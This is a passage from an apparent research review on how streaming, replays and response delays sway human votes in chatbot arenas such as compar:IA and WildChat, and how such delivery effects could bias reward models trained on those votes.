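Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that readers infer more effort when text appears gradually than when a full page appears at once. If so, streaming has the same effect as Buell and Norton's animation, though unintentionally. The second is that gradual text is easier to read because it sets a pace and holds attention. Readers are more likely to skim a block of text that appears all at once, so they may well miss parts of the answer and call it incomplete.

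Replays can't separate the two explanations, because they simultaneously changed the speed of the text, whether visitors saw it unfold and how long they had to follow it. Both explanations predict that replays lose votes, that there is a penalty when two replays appear side by side, and that the penalty is bigger for long answers. The labels also fit either explanation, since "superficial" could describe an answer that seemed effortless or one that the visitor barely read.

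If visitors take gradual display as a sign of effort, they rate streamed answers too highly. If instead they read streamed answers more carefully, votes between two streamed answers may be better informed, and the problem is that visitors don't give replays a fair reading. To distinguish these explanations, Chen and colleagues propose telling some readers that software sets the pace. This should weaken the effect if it comes from inferred effort, but not if it comes from easier reading.

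Other studies raise doubts about the effort explanation. Efendić and colleagues found that people thought more effort went into an algorithm's slow predictions but didn't think them more accurate as a result. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, had 254 people read a story of about 200 words with a human author label, an AI label or no label. People who thought a story had taken more effort enjoyed it more, even among those who saw the AI label. But the labels greatly changed how long people thought the story had taken without changing the average ratings. If believing that a story took more effort made people enjoy it more, the human label should have raised enjoyment, unless something else about the label offset it. People who like a story may instead assume that someone worked hard on it.

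The reading explanation also has problems. A replay stays on the screen, so visitors can take as long as they like to read it, and streamed text often appears much faster than people can read. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) cites a speed of about 133 tokens a second for GPT-4o mini, which is at least 15 times as fast as a good adult reader. If easier reading explains the penalty, replays should do worst against models that write slowly enough to follow. Researchers could check this in arena data.

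### Text speed in the laboratory

Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment that separates some of the factors a replay combines. They asked 297 people to imagine using an AI tool to help write a story or a business text. Participants read an opening passage, and when they pressed a button, the tool added a continuation. GPT-4 had written the continuations in advance, and the researchers randomly matched them to five ways of displaying them on screen.

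Three versions added the text in the normal order at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute. The slowest was a little faster than a person types, and the middle one a little faster than most people read. The fastest would show a 50-word passage in half a second. No version showed the text all at once, so this is the nearest equivalent to a replay. The other two versions added the characters backwards or in random order, both at 600 words a minute. Each participant saw every version twice and rated the text only after it was complete. The table gives average ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

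| How the text appeared | Comfort of reading | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 160 words a minute | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 600 words a minute | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 6,000 words a minute | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 600 words a minute, backwards | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| 600 words a minute, random order | −0.31 | 0.61 |

People rated the text's quality highest at 600 words a minute, although Zhou and colleagues had predicted no difference between the speeds. The researchers report that the rating was significantly higher than at both other speeds, but the lead over the slowest was only 0.06 points, and a rough calculation from the averages and standard deviations suggests that it could be chance. The 0.14-point lead over the fastest is more convincing.

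These results fit the easier-reading explanation better than the effort explanation. The backwards and random versions gave people as much time to watch the tool work as the 600-word version did, but the text was hard to follow as it appeared, and its ratings fell. The slowest version showed the tool working for almost four times as long but didn't make the text seem better. However, text that appears in a scrambled order can look like a malfunction, which may also have lowered the ratings. One participant said the backwards and random versions seemed at first to be making errors.

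The participants' comments support both accounts. Many described reading along and preferred a speed they could keep up with. One found the fast version overwhelming, and another said that slow text made it hard to pay attention. But a third enjoyed the slow version because it gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which suggested an accurate answer. Several also associated the speed with differences in the writing itself. They said that slow versions were too detailed, that fast ones lacked depth or that the random one was more creative, although they had seen different texts at each speed.

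Earlier research on reading from screens also somewhat supports the reading explanation. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Tombaugh and colleagues in which people understood text better when it appeared at about 300 words a minute than at half that speed or at more than 9,000 words a minute. If the same holds for chatbot answers, people who see a whole answer at once may take in less of it.

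Jin and Gong (2026) studied AI responses that appeared either word by word or line by line. According to Chen and colleagues, people accepted the word-by-word responses more readily because they felt more immersed, but this effect was weaker when they needed to understand the content. If gradual text worked by helping people understand, the effect should have been strongest in that case, so the finding fits better with the idea that gradual text holds attention. It suggests that careful raters, who have to understand both answers, might be less affected than casual ones.

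The laboratory effect on quality ratings is much smaller than the arena effect. Average ratings at 600 and 6,000 words a minute differ by about 0.17 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of the medium-speed text would beat a random rating of the fast text about 55% of the time, whereas new answers beat replays 78% of the time on compar:IA. The arena effect is probably larger partly because visitors see both kinds of delivery together, which seems to roughly double the penalty, based on the thumbs data. It is probably also larger because two models often give nearly the same answer to a simple question, so a slight preference for one delivery can decide the vote. Visitors who see no difference can also declare a tie, so the decisive votes leave out many of the people least affected by delivery.

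### Repeated prompts and assigned exercises

The lottery only covered prompts that people sent more than once, which means few of the visitors it included were asking something that only they wanted to know. Ten prompts account for 62% of the eligible answers, and many are short questions, such as what the capital of France is. However, more than half of the votes concern pairs of answers averaging over 1,500 characters.

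Many of the visitors were probably doing an exercise. They had chosen which models to compare in 81% of the eligible cases, against 26% in a larger sample of ordinary conversations that Chen and colleagues analyse elsewhere in the paper. A worksheet that specifies both the prompt and the models would produce this pattern. Termignon and colleagues report that a national digital-skills programme has built compar:IA into its curriculum and expects more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026. They also report that 89% of the prompts on the site are in French.

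Students who have to vote on an assigned question may read less carefully than people who need the answer, and so may react more to how it is delivered. But they can also check a simple fact more easily than a visitor can check a legal or medical answer. The penalty could therefore be larger or smaller on unusual, difficult questions. Professional contractors differ even more from the students, since they follow written guidelines and often have to justify their choices.

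Answers that appear all at once are also rare in live comparisons. Replays made up roughly 7% of first answers on compar:IA during the study, and they would hurt a model's ranking only if the site replayed its answers more often than its rivals'. If 10% of a model's answers were replays and all its opponents' answers were new, the main estimate implies its win rate would fall by about 2.6 points. In most live comparisons both answers stream, so the remaining question is whether an answer gains or loses by taking longer.

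## When an answer on screen takes longer to finish

Scale AI found that longer waits were associated with higher ratings on its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. The waits may not have caused the higher ratings, because long answers, hard questions and reasoning models all lengthen the wait, and a slow answer may win because its text is better.

A raw correlation between reply speed and continued chatting can mislead too. In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of real chatbot conversations, ChatGPT tended to reply faster as a conversation went on. People are also more likely to send another message when they are well into a conversation. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones, according to Chen and colleagues. Faster replies could therefore correlate with continued chatting even if users didn't care about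 speed.

Chen and colleagues needed delays unrelated to the answer. They found such delays on compar:IA, where the same model could take longer on some days than on others to write the same amount of text because the site or the model's provider was busy.

### Busy days as a natural experiment

Their study covers the first exchange in 324,029 conversations between February 2025 and May 2026, each with two newly written answers. Visitors waited a median of 26 seconds for the slower answer to finish. Of the conversations, 80,205 ended in a decisive vote.

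For each model in each month, Chen and colleagues first estimated how long an answer usually took, given its length and the length of any reasoning before it. They defined an answer's slowness as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual time to this usual time. If similar answers usually take 20 seconds, one that takes 40 has a slowness of 0.69, and one that takes 54 has a slowness of 1. The results below are per unit of slowness, which means a wait about 2.7 times as long.

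Slowness could still depend on content if some kinds of text take longer to write. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes the wait but has no other connection to how people vote. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* (Walker, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Doctors may give a drug mostly to patients already at higher risk, so comparing patients with and without it is misleading. But doctors also have prescribing habits, so researchers can use a doctor's prescriptions to earlier patients as an instrument for what the next patient gets.

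The instrument is congestion, measured by how slowly the same model answered other people on average that day. If a model was slow for everyone else on Tuesday, it was probably slow for this visitor too, whatever they asked. Each extra log unit of congestion was associated with 0.94 extra log units of slowness in the answers the visitor received. To estimate the effect of slowness, the researchers essentially divided the change in behaviour associated with congestion by the change in slowness associated with it. For votes, they used the difference in congestion between the two models.

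This method needs two assumptions. The first is that a model doesn't attract different visitors or different questions on the days when it is congested. If a teacher told 200 students to try the same model, for example, the students could slow it down and also change the mix of people voting on it. Chen and colleagues compared models within the same day, which removes the effect of anything that affects the whole site, such as a school holiday. When a model was congested, visitors didn't write longer prompts than usual, and they were no more likely to have chosen the models themselves. These results make cases like the classroom one less of a concern, though visitors could still have differed in ways the site didn't record.

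The second assumption, that congestion affects people's behaviour only by making answers slower, is less secure. Models wrote less reasoning when they were congested, which might have made their answers worse. But the difference was small, at about 9% per log unit of congestion, and congestion typically varied by only a tenth of a log unit. The server fault on compar:IA could also have slowed the site's interface. That would have affected both answers in a pair, so it is less of a problem for the results on votes than for those on whether visitors kept chatting.

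### No detectable gain in votes

The table shows how one log unit of slowness changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last column converts the congestion estimate into the effect of doubling the wait.

| Votes compared | All slowness | Congestion only | Doubling the wait, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two models on the same sides | +0.2 (0.4) | −2.9 (2.5) | −5.4 to +1.4 |
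| Same two models on either side | −1.0 (0.4) | −6.6 (3.2) | −8.9 to −0.2 |

Chen and colleagues prefer the first row, in which neither estimate differs detectably from zero. In the second row, slower answers lose votes, and the result is statistically significant.

The two rows differ because the second doesn't account for which model was on the left. Suppose model A is better than model B, and B ran slower than usual when the two were compared. B would lose most of the votes because it is weaker, but some of those losses would look like an effect of slowness. The first row avoids this by comparing votes only when A and B were on the same sides of the screen, which is a good reason to prefer it whatever its result.

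Both rows rule out a large gain from slower answers. Even at the favourable end of the first interval, doubling the wait would raise an even chance of winning to only 51.4%, a change of about 0.06 in log-odds, compared with 1.30 for Buell and Norton's display of work. A loss of votes, which Termignon and colleagues expected from slower answers, is harder to rule out. At the other end of the same interval, a model that took twice as long would win about 45% of votes it should have split evenly, which could easily change its place on a leaderboard.

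The estimate that uses all slowness is much more precise, and implies that doubling the wait changes the chance of winning by between −0.4 and +0.7 points. But it is reliable only if slow and fast answers of the same length, from the same model, are equally good. The congestion estimate doesn't depend on that assumption, but it comes from small delays. A typical change in congestion made answers about 10% slower, or two seconds on a 20-second answer, so the figure for a doubling is an extrapolation and could be wrong if visitors react only to very long delays.

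These comparisons also leave out each model's usual speed, since they only measure whether it was faster or slower than normal. This probably matters little, because the models are anonymous and visitors can't tell whether a 30-second wait is normal for either one. Leaving out the usual time spent on reasoning matters more, because a reasoning panel that fills up during the wait is the closest thing on compar:IA to Buell and Norton's display. These results don't show whether seeing that panel makes visitors more likely to vote for a model.

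Chen and colleagues also analyzed ten topics separately. Slower answers did worst on questions about society, losing 8.7 points per log unit (standard error 4.1), and gained 4.1 points in culture and the arts (2.0). The researchers call these results exploratory, and a few large estimates are unsurprising among ten topics. The loss of 3.5 points in science and technology (1.0) is harder to attribute to chance, but differences between models could explain it, because all the topic results use the less reliable comparison from the second row, without the congestion instrument.

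Slower answers got slightly worse thumbs ratings. Visitors gave a thumbs-up to about 6.0% of answers. The rate was 0.26 percentage points lower for an answer that was one log unit slower and 0.37 points higher for the answer beside it, probably because visitors reacted to the finished answer while they waited for the other. Slower answers also got more thumbs-down. When the researchers used only delays caused by congestion, the thumbs-down rate still rose by 0.61 points from a base of 2.8% (standard error 0.21). The site's leaderboard counts thumbs as well as votes, so it may slightly favour fast models even if the votes don't.

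### The first word and the last word

Tan, Yin and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more thoughtful when the first word took longer to appear. This is compatible with the results on votes, because the extra delay came only before the first word, while Chen and colleagues measured the total time until the last word appeared.

compar:IA also hides most differences in the wait for the first word, because it starts both answers together. Any credit for a thoughtful pause would probably go to both answers and cancel out in the vote. A null result on compar:IA therefore says little about what would happen on a site that showed each answer as soon as it was ready.

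Most of the remaining time may go unnoticed because visitors are still reading. A typical answer in the study was about 1,750 characters and took 20 seconds, or nearly 90 characters a second. *DiSCo* (2025), a paper on text streaming services, gives the reading speed of people aged 25 to 44 as four to five tokens a second, or roughly 20 characters. Even at half its usual speed, the text would appear faster than most people could read it, and visitors have two answers to read.

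Another possibility is that visitors give a slow answer credit for deliberation but also resent the wait, and the two effects cancel out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate shows only the net result. The site's display could add a third effect. If one model starts late, much of the other model's answer may appear in a block, as replays did. Visitors marked replays down, so a slow model might gain votes because of how the other model's answer appeared.

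Only the net effect matters for preference data, as long as it is similar for easy and hard questions. To check whether it is, researchers would need to vary the wait for the first word and the speed of the text separately, on questions of known difficulty.

### Visitors who don't ask again

A delay that slows both answers can't change which one wins, but it may still discourage people from continuing the conversation. To measure this, Chen and colleagues counted how often visitors asked a second question, which happened in 23.1% of conversations.

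Visitors were 1.8 percentage points less likely to ask another question for each log unit of slowness (standard error 0.2), or about 1.3 points for each doubling of the wait. The estimate using congestion is similar, at 2.0 points (standard error 1.0). Comparing faster and slower conversations by the same visitor also gives similar estimates, 1.5 points using all slowness and 2.4 using congestion.

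The congestion estimate is only just distinguishable from zero. If busy periods last several days, neighbouring days aren't independent evidence, and allowing for this raises the standard error to 1.1. The case for a real loss therefore depends partly on this noisy estimate agreeing with a more precise one that is more likely to be biased.

Most of the loss came from very long waits.

| Conversations, from fastest to slowest | Median wait | Share asking again, compared with the fastest tenth |
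|---|---|---|
| First eight tenths | 10 to 40 seconds | Within half a point |
| Ninth tenth | 55 seconds | 0.9 points lower |
| Slowest tenth | 111 seconds | 3.6 points lower |

An answer may therefore lose almost nothing when the wait doubles from 15 to 30 seconds, and the average of 1.3 points per doubling is a poor guide to any particular delay. These figures include slowness from every cause, so some of the pattern could come from the kinds of questions that produce unusually slow answers.

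In the analysis that used congestion, slow answers had no detectable effect on whether compar:IA visitors voted. They also had no detectable effect on whether visitors came back within a week. By contrast, Chi and colleagues found that programmers using Copilot Arena were less likely to accept either suggestion after a long wait. This may be because programmers can ignore the suggestions and keep typing, whereas compar:IA visitors who have already waited for two answers have little reason not to vote.

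### Everyday use of ChatGPT

People visit an arena to test models, so they may be more patient or less interested in continuing a conversation than ordinary users. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 4,378,514 ChatGPT replies from WildChat, dated April 2023 to July 2025. WildChat's users talked to one model at a time and gave no ratings. The median reply took six seconds, and users sent another message after 39.2% of replies.

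The instrument was again the delay that other people experienced with the same model, this time within the same hour. Users in busy hours wrote shorter messages, and fewer of them were in the United States. The researchers therefore compared models within the same hour, which removes any change in users that all the models shared. A model could still attract different people when it was busy, and a small difference in the share of US users remained.

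The table shows how much the chance of another message changes, in percentage points, for each unit of slowness. Because many replies were very short, the researchers added one second to all the times before taking logarithms. One unit is roughly the difference between waiting six seconds and 18.

| Replies | All slowness | Congestion only |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.3 (0.1) | −1.8 (0.7) |
| First reply in a conversation | −0.4 (0.1) | −1.2 (1.1) |
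| Later replies | −2.2 (0.1) | −3.6 (0.9) |
| GPT-3.5 models | −3.0 (0.2) | −1.9 (0.2) |
| GPT-4-class and o1 models | −0.3 (0.1) | +1.3 (1.4) |
| Users in the United States | not given | +1.4 (1.8) |

Overall, slower replies made people less likely to continue. But the congestion estimates show no detectable loss for first replies, for American users or for the newer models, which produced 72% of the replies. These estimates are imprecise, so a loss of a point or so is possible in each group. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-3.5, so it is risky to assume that people using today's models react the same way.

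The pattern across waiting times also differs from compar:IA's. On WildChat, most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next tenth, and much longer waits added little. Chen and colleagues point out that WildChat's replies were generally much faster. People used to getting answers in a few seconds may notice a small delay that an arena visitor would ignore.

People also stop when they have what they need, so a lost follow-up isn't necessarily bad. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer. Across the conversations they studied, later messages often contained complaints and rarely praise. Some of the follow-ups that delays prevented would probably have been requests to fix something.

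Delays can skew what developers learn from users' behavior after an answer. When a server is busy, some impatient users leave without sending another message. The same text will then look slightly worse to developers who treat another message as approval, and slightly better to those who look for complaints.

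## How a delay effect would pass from votes into a reward model

A reward model receives only the text of an answer. If the way answers are delivered sways votes, what the model learns from those votes depends on whether answers delivered differently are also worded differently.

### Adding delivery to the Bradley–Terry model

A delivery effect adds one term to the Bradley–Terry log-odds, much like the loading-time term in Scale AI's ranking formula:

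$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,(d_A - d_B)$$

Here $q$ is how good raters would find an answer if all answers arrived the same way, $d$ measures its delivery, and $b$ is the effect of one unit of $d$. For example, $d$ could be the length of the wait, or 1 for text that appears gradually and 0 for text that appears all at once.

Statisticians use similar terms for home advantage in sport, which is one of the motivations for *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025). Playing at home helps a team win without making it a stronger team, so a formula without the extra term would overrate a team that had played most of its matches at home.

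A reward model normally has no term for response delay. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Its examples include the rater's identity and the day of the week, and response delay also fits the definition.

The comparison of identical texts on compar:IA gives a rough value for $b$. The texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. In log-odds, these are 0.28 and −0.90, a difference of about 1.18. The examples below use this figure only as an illustration, since the effect could be much smaller for professional raters.

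### A delay that both answers share

If both answers take equally long, the delivery term is zero, so the delay does not affect the vote unless visible work amplifies differences in quality, as it seemed to in Buell and Norton's dating-site experiment.

Ratings of single answers have no such protection. Chen and colleagues found fewer thumbs-up when both answers were replays, a drop of about 0.30 on the log-odds scale. A model trained to predict thumbs-up from text would have to attribute that drop to the text.

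A delay effect does harm only if delivery varies within the dataset. Suppose a company streams every answer until March, when it starts showing some stored answers instantly and also switches to a model with a different writing style. Ratings would fall because of the faster delivery, but a reward model trained on the whole year's data could learn to give the new style lower scores.

### A delay unrelated to the text

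Now suppose a coin toss decides which answer in each pair appears gradually and which appears all at once. This adds 1.18 to answer A's log-odds of winning in half the votes and subtracts 1.18 in the other half. If A is truly one point better, it wins 89.8% of the votes when delivery helps it and 45.5% when delivery hurts it. Overall it wins 67.7%, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.74 in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

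| True gap | Wins with equal delivery | Wins with random delivery | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.0% | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 67.7% | 0.74 |
| 2.0 | 88.1% | 82.7% | 1.57 |

Collecting more votes doesn't remove this shrinkage. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, explain that adding a factor that affects the outcome to a logistic regression moves the coefficients of the other factors away from zero, even if it is unrelated to those factors. Leaving it out therefore makes their coefficients look smaller. *Making apples from oranges* points out that this also happens in a perfectly run randomised trial of any size.

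The shrinkage would normally be much smaller than in the table, because few pairs differ so much in delivery. If 7% of answers appeared at once, roughly the share on compar:IA during the study, the measured gap would be 0.96 instead of 1.

When the gaps are smaller, the developer needs more votes to tell which answer is better. In the coin-toss example, it would take nearly twice as many to establish a true gap of 1 with the same confidence. The smaller scores also count for less against the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, so training changes the model less. A developer can correct for that by reducing the penalty.

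Random delivery usually doesn't change how a reward model ranks answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model ranks answers by average quality if the noise from hidden context is independent, has the same distribution for every answer, and meets a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. But delivery might not affect all answers equally, and may matter less for very short ones.

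Random delivery can reverse the order in which a reward model ranks two answers. Suppose a long answer is 1.0 better than a typical rival and a short answer is 0.9 better, but random delivery affects only the long one. The long answer's measured lead shrinks to 0.74, while the short answer's stays at 0.9. Raters who compared the two directly would still choose the long answer about 52% of the time. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model's ranking follows each answer's average chance of beating all the others. If most comparisons were with typical rivals, the reward model would score the short answer higher.

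### A delay that goes with longer answers

Suppose the delivery gap between two answers is $c$ times the gap in their length, $\ell$, plus a remainder $e$ that has nothing to do with the text. The formula becomes

$$\text{log-odds} = (q_A - q_B) + bc\,(\ell_A - \ell_B) + b\,(e_A - e_B)$$

The last term is random noise, as in the coin-toss example. The middle term depends only on length, so the reward model can fit it by adding $bc$ to an answer's score for each unit of length.

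*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a causal diagram to describe the general problem, in which features such as length influence the learned reward but not the true one. If raters react to delay, length could raise the learned reward even when they don't care about length, as long as it correlates with delay.

The compar:IA data allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Chen and colleagues found that an answer about 2.7 times as long (one log unit) won 13.9 percentage points more often. They measured slowness relative to similar answers of the same length, so the 13.9 points include any effect of the extra time long answers usually take.

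In an estimate based on delays caused by congestion, one log unit of extra time lowered an answer's chance of winning by 2.9 points, with a 95% interval that reaches up to about +2.0. On WildChat, ChatGPT's response time rose by 0.61 log units for each log unit of extra text. At the upper limit, the extra time that comes with one log unit of text would therefore raise the chance of winning by 2.0 × 0.61, or 1.2 points, which is about 9% of the 13.9-point length effect.

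This calculation applies a figure from ChatGPT to votes on many other models. It also assumes that voters react to a delay caused by longer text as they do to one caused by a busy server, and that the effect of small delays can be scaled up to large ones. The two vote estimates were also made slightly differently, since only the one for time accounts for which model was on the left. If response time rose in exact proportion to length, the upper limit would be 14% instead of 9%.

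So the time an answer takes probably explains little of why long answers win. If the central estimate is right and slower answers lose 2.9 points per log unit, a longer answer loses about 1.8 points because of its extra time, and raters would favour length slightly more if every answer took the same time.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive French-language votes from compar:IA and found that long answers tend to contain more bold text and lists. This made it hard to distinguish how much each feature contributed to the votes. A reward model would face the same difficulty, so it could attribute an effect of delay to bold text or bullet points instead of length.

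### A delay that follows one model

On a leaderboard, each model has a single score, so a model whose answers usually arrive in a more favourable way gets a higher one. Many leaderboards report scores on an Elo-style scale, which comes from chess ratings. Zilinskas and colleagues convert a Bradley–Terry score $\beta$ to this scale with

$$\text{rating} = 1000 + \frac{400\,\beta}{\ln 10}$$

An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. The difference of 1.18 in log-odds between gradual and immediate display equals about 200 points. A model would lose that much if all its answers appeared immediately and all its rivals' answers appeared gradually.

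In a more plausible case, a tenth of a model's answers are replays and its rivals' answers are all new. A penalty of 27 percentage points per replay would then lower a 50% win rate to 47.3%, a drop of about 19 Elo points. For comparison, Zilinskas and colleagues found that using one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, or about 18 Elo points, after they accounted for length and other features.

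For two evenly matched models, Chen and colleagues' 95% interval for the effect of doubling the wait runs from a loss of 38 points to a gain of 10 on the same scale. Applying these figures to a leaderboard assumes that voters react the same way to a model that is always slow as to one that is slower than usual.

A reward model usually has no input for which model wrote an answer, but the writing style may indicate it. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted compar:IA's ranking for formatting alone, a large model from the French company Mistral fell from third place to 24th, which suggests that models differ a lot in how they format their answers. If a heavily formatted model also gained votes from how its answers were delivered, a reward model trained on those votes could learn to reward its formatting, and a language model trained with that reward model might adopt the style.

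More votes would make the skewed result look more certain without reducing the error. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem in robotics, where standard methods soon stopped improving with more preference data because the extra examples reinforced their reliance on misleading features.

### What happened with length and assertiveness

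Research on answer length shows that a slight tendency in human choices can strongly affect a trained model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ran the full RLHF process on three datasets and measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one, how closely the reward model's scores followed length, and how much of the improvement in reward remained among answers of similar length.

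| Dataset | Source of the choices | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Reward gain left at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical question site | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | Automatically generated | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The WebGPT result is the most relevant because people made the choices. They preferred the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the reward model's scores closely tracked length, and training increased the model's average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. Almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

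Singhal and colleagues then replaced the WebGPT reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. The resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, and the model trained with the real reward model did so in 58%. However, language models made these comparisons, and they may also favour long answers.

A longer answer can be better, so a correlation between reward and length isn't necessarily a mistake. The best evidence that the imbalance in the data matters is an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues removed some examples so that the preferred answer was longer no more often than it was shorter. On Stack, the correlation disappeared, and the trained model wrote much shorter answers that won 57% of comparisons with the standard version. On RLCD, however, the correlation hardly changed.

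Singhal and colleagues also tracked how the reward models learned, and found that they remained unsure about most pairs. The models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. Length seems to have been an easy pattern to learn from otherwise noisy data.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify what the reward model has learned. A number, $\lambda$, sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Singhal and colleagues usually set it to 0.04. In theory, the best model under this penalty changes the probability of answer A relative to answer B by a factor of $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$, where $r$ is an answer's reward. The upper limit of 1.2 percentage points for the time effect corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.04, that gap would multiply the probability of the longer of two otherwise equal answers,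 relative to the shorter one, by about 3.5. Real training stops well short of this theoretical best, but the calculation shows why a bias that barely affects votes can still be worth checking.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models can rely on surface features more than people do. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and compared reward models' choices with people's. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

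The reward models' training data contained some of the same tendencies. When only one of two answers used a structured format such as a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. People in the new comparisons also liked structured answers, and the reward models' preference for structure was close to theirs. The gap between the models' preferences and people's was much larger for jargon, even though the training data favoured jargon less than structure. The size of a bias in the votes is therefore a poor guide to how strong it will be in a reward model.

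Assertiveness is a closer parallel to delivery because both can change how accurate an answer seems, separately from how accurate it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used hidden instructions to make models answer confidently or cautiously. Judged against the researchers' own careful checks, paid raters missed more factual errors in the confident answers. Similarly, voters on compar:IA called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

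The evidence that assertiveness reached a trained model is weaker than the evidence that length did. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, which would give a reward model a pattern to learn. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with answers of similar quality. But the models differed in other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

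Since length and assertiveness are features of the text itself, they are a guide only to delays that go along with such a feature.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No one appears to have published an experiment training a reward model on preference data collected with deliberately varied response delays. *Preference Learning with Response Time* and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) both use raters' decision times instead.

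*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports the nearest experiment on interfaces. The researchers changed the wording of the question they asked raters, which shifted the raters' preferences and the reward function learned from them, though the effect varied between the environments tested. A small change to how people give their judgements can therefore carry through to the learned reward. However, the new wording changed what people were judging, whereas a delay leaves the question the same.

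Siththaranjan and colleagues provide evidence from an Anthropic dataset of chatbot answers, in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models trained on these choices didn't receive the instructions the raters had followed. The researchers tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, but one trained on both halves did so for 25.1%. Information missing from the reward model's input had therefore affected what it rewarded. Here too, the instructions changed which texts raters preferred, so the effect could reach the reward model through the text.

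Ties may also matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes research in which training on ties reduced reward models' overall reliance on misleading features. This makes sense because a tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length didn't matter to the rater. On compar:IA, voters were less likely to declare a tie when one of the answers was a replay. Uneven delivery could therefore remove some of the ties that would make a reward model rely less on surface features.

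Researchers could begin with a simulation that uses the formula with the delivery term to generate new votes on existing pairs of answers. One version would assign the simulated delays at random, and another would link them to answer length. If the reasoning above is right, the random delays should shrink the reward model's scores, while the linked delays should make the model favour longer answers. Rewriting one feature at a time, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would be a suitable test.

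To measure how strongly real raters react to delays, researchers would have to assign delays to real answers, because a simulation can't show this. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends this kind of data collection, in which targeted interventions control the hidden factors in preference data, over relying on whatever data users produce. Researchers could then train one reward model on votes with random delays and another on votes where longer answers also took longer. Comparing the two would show how much of a real delay effect reaches the scores.

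## Equalising, randomising and adjusting for delay

A company that collects preference data can deal with the delay effect without knowing how large it is. It can change how answers reach its raters, or record the delays and correct for them later. The right choice depends on whether the votes should measure the text alone or the whole service, including its speed.

Any difference in how answers are delivered is a confound for a developer training a reward model. A leaderboard for people choosing a chatbot should take speed into account, but delays that slow both answers can't be detected from votes alone. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting preference scores together with how often people ask another question.

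Zheng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *FlagEval-Arena*, describe an arena that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs for a mainly Chinese-speaking public. When they first added reasoning models, they learned little from the votes because visitors strongly preferred models that answered much faster. They give no figures, and the models differed in more than speed. This kind of preference is useful for ranking services, but it is weak evidence of which model writes better.

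Zheng and colleagues responded with a separate "Deep Thinking" mode, in which at least one of the two models reasons at length. The site removes one visible sign of work by hiding the reasoning until after the vote, but visitors can still see the difference in speed because they can start reading one answer while the other model is still reasoning. Visitors who choose to wait may also ask different questions from everyone else.

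### Giving both answers the same delivery

The simplest way to get votes based on the text alone is to have both models finish before the rater arrives. FlagEval-Arena does this for video. Clips take too long to generate while someone waits, so visitors vote on clips made in advance from a fixed set of prompts. The drawback is that raters can't ask their own questions.

Companies that already collect data this way don't need to control for the model's writing time, because their raters never experience it. But the two answers also have to appear in the same way. compar:IA's replays were written in advance too, and they lost votes when they appeared at once beside answers that streamed. Companies therefore need other controls if they mix stored answers with new ones or start letting their raters hold live conversations.

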